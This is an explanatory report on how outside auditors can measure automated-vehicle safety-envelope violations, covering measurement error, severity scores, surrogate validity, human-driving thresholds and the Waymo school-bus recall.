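The positions are accurate enough for most envelope calculations. The accelerations are less reliable, which matters when the auditor checks whether a car made the proper response. With an error of 1.2 m/s², a car braking at 3 m/s² could appear to exceed a required 4 m/s². The figures also come from one vehicle and one drone, and the fixed cameras may be less accurate because they view the road at an angle.

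In the four runs, human drivers followed one another through the intersection at distances from long to short. They communicated with each other and chose gaps they could safely maintain, but the software detected an envelope violation in every run, including the one with the longest gap. It also recorded a failure to respond properly each time, because neither driver braked or accelerated noticeably. The tracking errors are probably too small to explain violations in all four runs. More likely, the chosen parameters require more room than people normally leave. If so, an auditor who used them on public traffic would flag a large share of ordinary drivers.

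Jammula and colleagues applied the measures to ordinary traffic in the county's video and examined how different parameters and thresholds affected the results. IAM funded the work and the county supplied the video, so no developer controlled the data. The measures are less independent of the industry, because Weast, then at Intel, co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced them.

### How errors move the envelope

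In the running example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the ego vehicle can brake at 4 m/s², which gives an envelope of 40.4 metres. If the outside observer overestimates the ego vehicle's speed by 1 m/s, the formula gives 46.3 metres. A car that is really following at a safe 43 metres then goes down as a violation. Errors in the lead car's speed have a smaller effect:

| Error in the measured speeds | Calculated envelope |
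|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Ego vehicle 1 m/s too fast | 46.3 m |
| Ego vehicle 1 m/s too slow | 34.8 m |
| Lead car 1 m/s too fast | 37.8 m |
| Lead car 1 m/s too slow | 42.8 m |
| Both cars 1 m/s too fast | 43.7 m |
| Ego vehicle 1 m/s too fast, lead car 1 m/s too slow | 48.7 m |

Underestimating speed is just as misleading. If the observer measures the ego vehicle at 19 m/s, a real gap of 38 metres passes the check even though it is 2.4 metres too short. Errors that affect both cars equally, such as those from a camera that stretches all distances along the road, partly cancel out.

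The speed errors in Anthem were less than half as large as those in the table. If the software overestimated the ego vehicle's speed and underestimated the lead car's by 0.44 m/s each, the worst average in the four runs, the envelope would grow to 44.0 metres. If errors in position and length also made the gap look about a metre too short, the software would record a violation for any real gap below 45 metres. A cautious auditor would therefore want a margin of nearly five metres before reporting a violation, and more if single readings are much worse than the average.

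This effect is still small compared with that of the choice of parameters. Assuming that the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 shortens the envelope by 18.4 metres, about four times that margin, and better cameras would do little to settle which braking rate to assume.

Como tested a wider range of conditions in simulation, starting from a near miss between two cars and varying the speeds by up to 5 mph, the initial distance by up to 5 metres and the moment of braking by up to 2.5 seconds. The 460 runs ranged from no violation to a collision. Como expected most real measurement systems to be more accurate than that, and the drone's speed errors were below 1 mph. The variations also changed how the cars actually drove, so the runs show how sensitive the outcome is but do not give an error rate for a roadside camera.

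*The Effects of Measurement Uncertainty and Error on Operational Safety Assessment* (Kidambi, Wishart and colleagues) examines error rates more directly, assessing how measurement errors lead to false alarms and missed violations. These errors matter most when vehicles drive close to the threshold. In the running example, a 15-metre gap is a violation whichever camera measures it, but a 41-metre gap could be measured as a violation or a pass. An auditor can therefore separately report clear violations, clear passes and cases too close to the threshold to classify.

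### What an outsider cannot measure

Roadside video shows how hard a car brakes on one occasion, which may be much less than its maximum. A car that slows for a red light at 2 m/s² may be able to brake at 8 m/s². Recording an emergency stop at 7 m/s² proves the car could brake at least that hard on that road on that day, but most cars never make such a stop in front of the camera. The observer therefore has to assume a maximum, and the developer can reply that the car brakes harder. A track test would measure the maximum if the auditor could get hold of the car.

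Response time is also hard to infer from outside the vehicle. The observer can measure how long after the lead car the ego vehicle starts to brake. When the gap is long, though, an ADS may detect the lead car's brake lights at once but not brake because it does not need to slow down yet. A 1.5-second delay in the video could therefore reflect slow software or a sensible decision to wait. The observer can distinguish the two only in a sudden event that leaves no time to wait.

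An observer also does not know what the car was about to do. A car that closes up behind a slow van may be about to change lanes, in which case the short gap would last only a second. Harper and colleagues' simulated overtaking test showed that this can matter a lot, since the same manoeuvre passed or failed depending on the driving style the tester assumed.

A robotaxi driven by a human test driver looks much the same from above as one driven by its ADS, and nothing on the outside shows which software version is running. An auditor who wants to compare two releases needs to get that information from the company.

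### Few rare events at any one place

A fixed camera records every vehicle that passes, whoever built it, so an auditor can compare human drivers and several makes of automated vehicle on the same stretch of road in the same weather. An auditor cannot make that comparison from a company's log. But the camera records each vehicle for only a few seconds.

Suppose a camera covers 100 metres of road and a company's robotaxis drive past it 100 times a day. The camera observes 10 kilometres of their driving a day, so it would need about 440 years to observe a million miles. Ten kilometres a day is enough to measure common behaviour such as following distance, because each pass behind another car adds a measurement, but it is far too little to measure events that happen once in a million miles.

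*Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) uses data from portable cameras at 18 Minnesota intersections without traffic lights. Researchers mounted the cameras on poles up to 30 feet (9 metres) high and recorded in daylight for two weeks at each site. One trained person reviewed all the video and labelled 3,314 encounters between drivers and pedestrians, or about 13 per site per day. Nearly all the drivers were presumably human. If one vehicle in 100 had been a robotaxi, the project would have captured about 33 robotaxi encounters.

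An auditor can improve the odds by choosing the location. IAM looked for other sites in Arizona with frequent collisions or with automated vehicles already on the road. Results from such sites may not apply to a whole city.

### Robotaxis in service

Few researchers have published outside measurements of how robotaxis in commercial service move through traffic. One example is *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling* (2025), which tracks driverless robotaxis in helicopter video of the Phoenix area and compares the results with the driving data Waymo publishes from its own sensors. It examines how cars move off at intersections, slow to a stop and change lanes.

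The robotaxis in the aerial video behaved differently from those in Waymo's data, even after the researchers corrected for errors in their own measurements. They concluded that the published data may be unreliable for modelling how these cars behave, and recommended checking such data for artefacts of smoothing, which removes jitter from recorded tracks. Smoothing could also affect an envelope audit, because it can make a brief burst of hard braking look milder.

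The comparison does not show that Waymo's sensors recorded any particular gap wrongly, because the two datasets cover different trips. Waymo's published data is also a selection for researchers, not the complete log that a regulator could demand. A direct test would need the car's raw sensor data and an outside recording of the same road at the same time, which the researchers recommend for future data releases. An auditor could then check how often the log records a gap as 45 metres when it is really 38.

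Outsiders can also count crashes without a company's help, but they often need the company's mileage to calculate a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* bases this on about 50 million driverless miles. Of the 89 Waymo crashes in the study, 64 happened in driverless operation. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no mileage was available for other companies.

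### School-bus cameras in Austin

The best-documented case of outsiders finding a fault in a robotaxi fleet involves a traffic rule rather than a distance envelope. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. According to School Transportation News, a trade publication, the Austin school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. The system automatically sends footage of suspected violations to a contractor, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains.

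These cameras avoid much of the coverage problem because they travel with the buses and record when the violation can happen. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. But at that rate, a single bus would record a Waymo car illegally passing it only about once in 346 school weeks, so it took a whole fleet of buses to record this many. In one recording, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

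NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) had already opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta, where a driverless Waymo car had stopped for a bus and then driven around it near students getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before. The Austin count gave the agency firmer evidence. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the 19 incidents in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall.

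Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause, which no bus camera could have shown. The cars had a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

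Waymo's monitoring had detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October, before the district's letter. The cameras still gave the district and NHTSA a count that did not come from Waymo. Waymo listed 12 citations that it linked to this software behaviour, while the district listed every illegal pass it had recorded.

The district's count also helped test Waymo's software fix. Five of the 19 passes came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Waymo's recall report says the update reached the cars gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old version. Later passes are stronger evidence that the fix was incomplete. Education Week (2026) describes one on 19 December, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared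 to cross to the bus. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass on 25 March.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

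One of the later passes had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of this pass, which happened on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. On video this looks like the earlier passes, but a software update that only stops cars from giving way to buses too readily would not have prevented it. Investigators needed the messages between the car and the assistant to tell the two causes apart.

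Five other vehicles passed the same bus. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district has recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million a year across the United States. These figures don't show whether a Waymo car is more or less likely than a human driver to pass a stopped bus, because nobody outside the company knows how many stopped buses its cars have encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle. It also asked for the planned paths, the predicted movements of other road users and an explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation.

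## Judging safety from envelope violations

Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 recorded violations of the safety envelope by a robotaxi fleet in a month. To judge the fleet's safety from that number, the auditor needs to know whether the violations really happened, how close they came to causing harm, and whether vehicles that violate the envelope more often also crash more often.

### Violations that never happened

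Small measurement errors matter mainly when the gap is close to the threshold, but faulty perception data can also produce false violations that look extreme. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) tested a safe-distance rule on recordings that Waymo publishes for researchers. In some scenes the detected vehicles overlapped, and an envelope test treats overlapping vehicles as having no gap between them. These errors appeared among the worst results, so an auditor who reviews the most severe violations first may start with cars that never came close to each other.

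One event can also produce many violations. In Como's simulated cut-ins, the result switched back and forth between violation and no violation, as it did in Harper and colleagues' overtaking video. The other car was already too close longitudinally while still in the next lane, so even a slight turn by either car made their projected paths cross and triggered a violation. An auditor could merge violations less than a second apart, but would have to do this for every fleet to keep the counts comparable.

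### How hard the car would have to brake

A simple count gives a violation of half a metre the same weight as one of 20 metres. One alternative, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* mentions, is to measure how long the ego vehicle fails to resolve the dangerous situation. Como, Wishart and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Severity of Safety Envelope Violations*, introduced another, the minimum required deceleration (MRD). This is the steady braking that the ego vehicle would need, starting immediately, to avoid hitting the lead car. Rearranging the RSS formula and leaving out the response time gives

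MRD = v² / (2d + u²/c)

where v and u are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the lead car, d is the measured gap and c is the lead car's braking rate. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², a 30-metre gap requires braking at 3.6 m/s². A 15-metre gap requires 5.0 m/s², and a 5-metre gap 6.7.

Como calculates a severity score by dividing the MRD by the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration. If that maximum is 8 m/s², the three gaps score 0.45, 0.63 and 0.83. At a score of 1, braking is no longer certain to prevent a crash. The 30-metre gap violates the 40.4-metre envelope from the earlier example, but it requires only moderate braking of 3.6 m/s², which a driver can manage on a wet road without leaving the lane. But the formula optimistically assumes that the car brakes at once. After a half-second delay, the car would need to brake at 4.4 m/s².

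Whether a violation ends in a crash depends partly on luck. In two of Como's simulations, both cars were travelling at 45 mph, and the rear car began to brake 3.5 seconds after the lead car. They collided when the lead car braked at an average of 0.68 g, but narrowly missed each other when it braked at 0.50 g. Como therefore calculates the required braking for a range of lead-car behaviour, from 10 to 100 percent of its maximum braking, to show whether a harder stop would have caused a crash.

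Como also does not count a violation against the ego vehicle if another road user caused it and the ego vehicle responds properly. If another driver cuts in so closely that the ego vehicle would immediately need to brake harder than it can, even a crash does not count against it. This is fair as long as the figure for the vehicle's maximum braking is right, but a developer who understated that figure could get more crashes classified as unavoidable.

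To apply the measure to real crashes, Como and colleagues used simulation software to reconstruct car-following collisions from government databases. They calculated the envelope violations and the MRD from the simulated motion and compared them across scenarios. Such reconstructions can show how a violation develops into a crash and when braking could still have prevented it. Because every case ended in a crash, they cannot be used to estimate how many equally severe violations end harmlessly.

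### Scoring a whole scenario

Como's dissertation combines five severities into one score for each scenario. They cover the envelope violation, a late or missing response to it, any collision, harsh acceleration or braking, and breaches of traffic law. The full method also adjusts for how difficult and relevant the scenario is and how realistic the test was. In the published results, the score is simply 100 percent minus the average of the five severities:

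| Scenario | Envelope severity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rear-end crash | 1.00 | 58.6% |
| Simulated near miss | 0.90 | 67.3% |
| Simulated braking without a near miss | 0.35 | 90.0% |
| Simulated side-impact crash at a junction | 1.00 | 56.8% |
| Real steady driving, longest gap | 0.29 | 74.1% |
| Real steady driving, shortest gap | 0.72 | 65.6% |

The simulated results are in a sensible order, but the real ones don't fit that order. The drivers in the last row followed each other through the Anthem intersection by arrangement and without incident, yet they scored lower than the near miss. They lost 20 points for not braking in response to the violation, although nothing happened that required braking. The junction crash scored only nine points lower than this uneventful drive, even though it carried a 16.2 percent risk of severe or fatal injury to people in the turning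 car.

Averaging causes much of the problem. In the rear-end crash, the impact lowered the score by only 0.1 points because it was mild, whereas speeding would lower it by 20 points because any breach of traffic law gets the full severity of 1. Harsh braking also lowered the near miss's score more than the crash's, although harder braking might have prevented the crash.

Como suggests treating any collision as a failure, or reporting separate scores for normal driving, near misses and collisions. *Evaluating Automated Vehicle Scenario Navigation Using the Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Methodology* (Como and Wishart, 2023) develops the method further. The extended method combines evaluations of collisions, near misses and events without a collision, and developers would include the results in the vehicle's safety case. Separate scores avoid some of the odd comparisons in the table, but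 they don't settle how many near misses are as bad as one crash.

Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), at the self-driving company Nuro, propose measuring near misses and crashes on one scale. For a conflict between two road users, their software identifies who started it, who had to respond and when the response began. It then simulates other ways a human might have responded. Crash models use the impact speeds from these simulations to estimate the probability of injury or property damage, which Roy-Singh and colleagues call "fractional collisions". For example, if a near miss would have injured someone in two of 100 equally likely versions, it would count as 0.02 injuries, and 50 such events would add up to one expected injury. An auditor could compare that total with the number of injuries that actually happen. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the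 model of human reactions.

### Do violations predict crashes?

Traffic researchers use near misses, hard braking and similar events as substitutes for crash data, and call them surrogate safety measures. According to *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), researchers have long debated what makes a surrogate valid. On one view, a surrogate is valid if it leads to the same conclusions as crash data, so it can be valid for one purpose but not another.

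That paper validates hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on individual stretches of road. Transportation Pooled Fund's *Calibration of Microscopic Traffic Simulation Using Driver Behavior and Car-Following Metrics* comes closer to the safety envelope, because its measures include the spacing between an instrumented car and the car ahead. In crash models, such measures had consistent and significant links with the number of multi-vehicle crashes. Both results help a road authority find dangerous roads, but they do not show that a particular car or fleet is dangerous, since a badly designed junction can make even careful drivers brake hard.

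*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more sceptical, describing surrogate measures as reliable for ranking events by severity but not for calculating crash risk. Many events with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and the correlation between surrogate measures and crashes varies with the setting, threshold and study design. Some researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate crash rates from near misses. For example, they can extrapolate from how often cars pass within two metres, one metre and half a metre of each other to how often they collide. But these estimates depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the rarest events.

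There is even less evidence for RSS. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) described the relationship between safety metrics for automated vehicles and data on everyday driving as "not well explored". No published study seems to have tested yet whether drivers who violate RSS distances more often also have more crashes.

The data for such a study may already exist. SHRP 2, an American project, recorded people driving their daily trips in six places. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports that the collection covers 34.5 million miles and includes about 7,000 verified near-crashes. If the recordings measure the gaps well enough, researchers could compare each driver's violation rate with that driver's later crashes. Near-crashes would be a weaker test, because software found the candidates by searching for signs such as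 harsh acceleration and swerving. A driver who follows too closely has to brake harder when the car ahead slows, so some correlation would come from the search method. The search could also have missed close calls in which nobody reacted.

### How often people break the rule

Ordinary drivers violate safe distances so often that a single violation is weak evidence of unsafe driving. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) examined recorded traffic in Germany and China, using a safe-distance rule similar to RSS with a one-second reaction time. The German drivers were too close about 8 percent of the time. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. The rate was much higher than in earlier work that left out the reaction time.

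*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* found that, across 14.3 million data points, more than half of drivers kept strictly to its safe-distance rule and most of the rest broke it slightly. The overall compliance score was 0.867, where 1 means perfect compliance. The score reflects how far drivers broke the rule as well as how often, so it does not mean that they were too close 13 percent of the time.

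These rates depend on the parameters, which researchers sometimes choose to match what drivers consider normal. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied RSS to drone recordings of German motorways. It assumed a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² during that time, and braking at 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the lead car. The rear car's braking value makes the envelope roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 metres and these values give about 48.

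Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a human crash rate of one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If the German figure of 8 percent held for all driving, drivers would be too close for 80,000 hours per fatal accident of any kind. A violation could still multiply the risk many times over, but almost every violation would end without serious harm. An auditor therefore learns more from comparing violation rates under similar conditions than from any one event.

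### Thresholds from human driving

Since people violate the envelope so often, one option is to require an automated vehicle to do no worse than human drivers. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose core members included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Cruise (AutoVision News, 2023), has published guidance for setting performance thresholds. The guidance (AVSC, 2023) compares an ADS's on-road behaviour with that of human drivers and assesses how similar and predictable it is. EV Design & Manufacturing reports that the targets in the guidance's worked example come from recordings of manually driven vehicles.

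The comparison is easy to explain to the public, and it can reveal odd behaviour that the developer had not thought to test for. Predictability is itself a safety benefit, because other drivers have to anticipate what the automated vehicle will do. The guidance is less binding than a standard. Jost writes in *SAE releases latest best practice for automated vehicle safety* that such documents are possible precursors to standards and may contain data that is not yet broadly accepted.

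The main objection to judging an ADS against human drivers is that common behaviour can be dangerous. If one human lane change in four leaves too little room, an ADS that leaves too little room equally often would match human drivers and still put the car behind at risk. An ADS that always leaves enough room would look unusual by comparison.

A calibration by Intel and Arizona researchers illustrates the difficulty. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, describes three hours of recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles at two places on Los Angeles freeways. The researchers classified a car-following event as safety-critical if a car braked at 4 m/s² or harder, which happened in 0.15 percent of cases, and as safe otherwise. In one of their two methods, they then searched for RSS parameters that made the envelope at least as long as the gaps in the safety-critical events and as close as possible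 to the gaps in the safe ones.

This makes good use of data with few or no crashes, but a driver who tailgated for a minute and never had to brake hard would count as safe. The parameters then partly reflect how often drivers follow closely without having to brake hard.

Elli also reduced the response time from 1.92 seconds to 0.5 seconds, the value assumed for an automated vehicle. With the other values from the 20 m/s example and braking at 6 m/s², this would shorten the envelope from 64.4 to 22.0 metres. The change is reasonable if the vehicle really responds in half a second, but the shorter envelope no longer describes the gaps that human drivers keep.

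The standard of "human driving" can also be defined in several ways. Perren and colleagues list three on which Britain's Law Commissions consulted: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, and an improvement on the average driver. Someone who follows too closely 8 percent of the time may be average but is hardly careful. They note that nobody systematically collects suitable human data on a large scale. They recommend a new study that records human drivers the same way as automated vehicles, in comparable places and conditions, and they propose that the regulator develop the thresholds.

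### Waiting for crashes

*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) sets out the RAND Corporation's framework for judging the safety of automated vehicles before enough crash data exists. The framework grew out of work that Uber's self-driving group had requested, according to RAND's *Safe Enough*. It relies heavily on leading measures. One is "roadmanship", which Blumenthal defines in *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety* as driving safely without creating hazards and responding well to hazards that others create. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) gives following distance and a tendency towards near misses as signs of roadmanship.

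The argument for judging safety from envelope violations was strongest when fleets were small. Waymo's fleet has since driven far enough for IIHS to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Crashes measure harm directly, while judging safety from following distances requires assuming that short gaps lead to crashes. A regulator with enough crash data might reasonably question the need to study following distances.

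One reason to judge safety from envelope violations is that detecting a change from crash counts takes a long time. The 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study amount to about 1.3 per million miles. If a software update raised that rate by half, an analyst would need about 60 million miles with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase at the 5 percent significance level. A change in the rate of fatal crashes, which are much rarer, would take far longer to detect, but a change in following distance might show up within days.

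Data from large fleets can also be used to test how well the leading measures track risk. Because nobody can establish that link before deployment, Perren and colleagues recommend collecting the data early and refining the measures over time. An operator with 200 million miles of logs could check whether the roads, software versions or driving conditions with more envelope violations also had more crashes. If they did, a regulator would have better grounds for applying the same measure to a company with 200 cars. The results might not transfer to a different ADS, so the regulator would still need to check them as the smaller fleet grew.

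### When one envelope controls and grades the car

Even a strong link between violations and crashes in human driving might not hold for a car with an on-board checker. A person who follows too closely may also be distracted, impatient or a poor judge of speed, and any of these can cause other kinds of crash. A checker can correct the following distance without correcting anything else. The car would then commit few violations but could still misjudge a pedestrian or turn across oncoming traffic.

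The problem is greatest when the checker and the auditor use the same envelope. *Vision Zero* explains that RSS can run on top of any driving policy, even a human driver, and brake whenever the distance becomes unsafe. An audit with the same formula and parameters then measures how well this mechanism works. A low violation count helps verify that the checker runs, reacts in time and controls the brakes, but it is almost no evidence that the required distance is long enough.

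Sharing an envelope can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two fleets drive at 20 m/s in the conditions of the running example. Fleet A has a checker that assumes braking at 6 m/s², and its cars always follow at 25 metres. Fleet B has no such checker, and its cars follow at 45 metres 95 percent of the time and at 20 metres the rest of the time.

| Braking assumed in the audit | Required gap | Fleet A in violation | Fleet B in violation |
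|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 0% of the time | 5% of the time |
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 100% of the time | 5% of the time |

Fleet A looks perfect when the audit uses the same braking assumption as the fleet's own checker, but far worse when the audit is based on weaker brakes. Neither row shows which fleet is safer, because that depends on how hard the cars can actually brake and what happens during Fleet B's short gaps.

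A high count is more informative in this situation. If a car that enforces a 22-metre envelope often follows at 18 metres for several seconds, either the checker is failing, or other drivers keep cutting in and the car is slow to restore the gap. Either problem deserves investigation, even if nobody has shown that 22 metres is the right number.

### Separating the audit from the checker

One remedy is for the auditor to use different parameters from those on board, which are partly a compromise with comfort and progress. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a page for its open-source RSS library, calls its values "only suggestions" and gives an initial response time chosen not to be too restrictive. An auditor does not have to keep the car moving and can repeat the calculation for several braking rates, as in the table. The auditor could also report the required deceleration, which does not depend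 on the developer's claim about its own brakes. In the example, a car following at 25 metres would need to brake at 4.0 m/s² if it started at once and at 5.0 m/s² if it started half a second later.

A different formula would also help, though each one fails to detect some unsafe situations. Time-to-collision, for example, does not detect a car following too closely at the same speed as the car ahead.

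Changing the parameters does not correct an object list that omits a cyclist, so the auditor also needs data from other sources. These could include roadside cameras, as well as the police reports, reports from the public and incident investigations that Perren and colleagues recommend.

Giving the envelope a different owner is harder, because most of the expertise is in the industry. In Arizona, the Institute of Automated Mobility set out to choose parameter values from American driving data. According to the institute's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, the model that informs this work came from Mobileye, one of its members. AVSC's members likewise include companies that would have to meet its thresholds. This does not make the numbers wrong, but a regulator could have them recalculated by someone with no product to sell. Under the scheme Perren and colleagues propose, manufacturers would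 calculate the indicators and the regulator would compare them with human driving.

Audit findings can improve the on-board envelope. Perren and colleagues want the results to go back to the manufacturer, to test whether its safety case still holds and identify any necessary corrections. They also want approval authorities to use the results to find where the approval tests fall short. Suppose Fleet A's developer tests its brakes on a wet track and measures a deceleration of only 4 m/s². It could lengthen the envelope in rain from 22.0 to 40.4 metres, verify the revised checker and release it. The auditor would then look for side effects, such as more needless braking or more drivers cutting into the longer gaps.

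Once the developer adopts the 40.4-metre envelope, the auditor's count of violations at that distance will fall too, whether or not 40.4 metres is enough. So the auditor has to keep some measures that the checker does not directly control, such as crash rates and gaps measured by roadside cameras in the rain.
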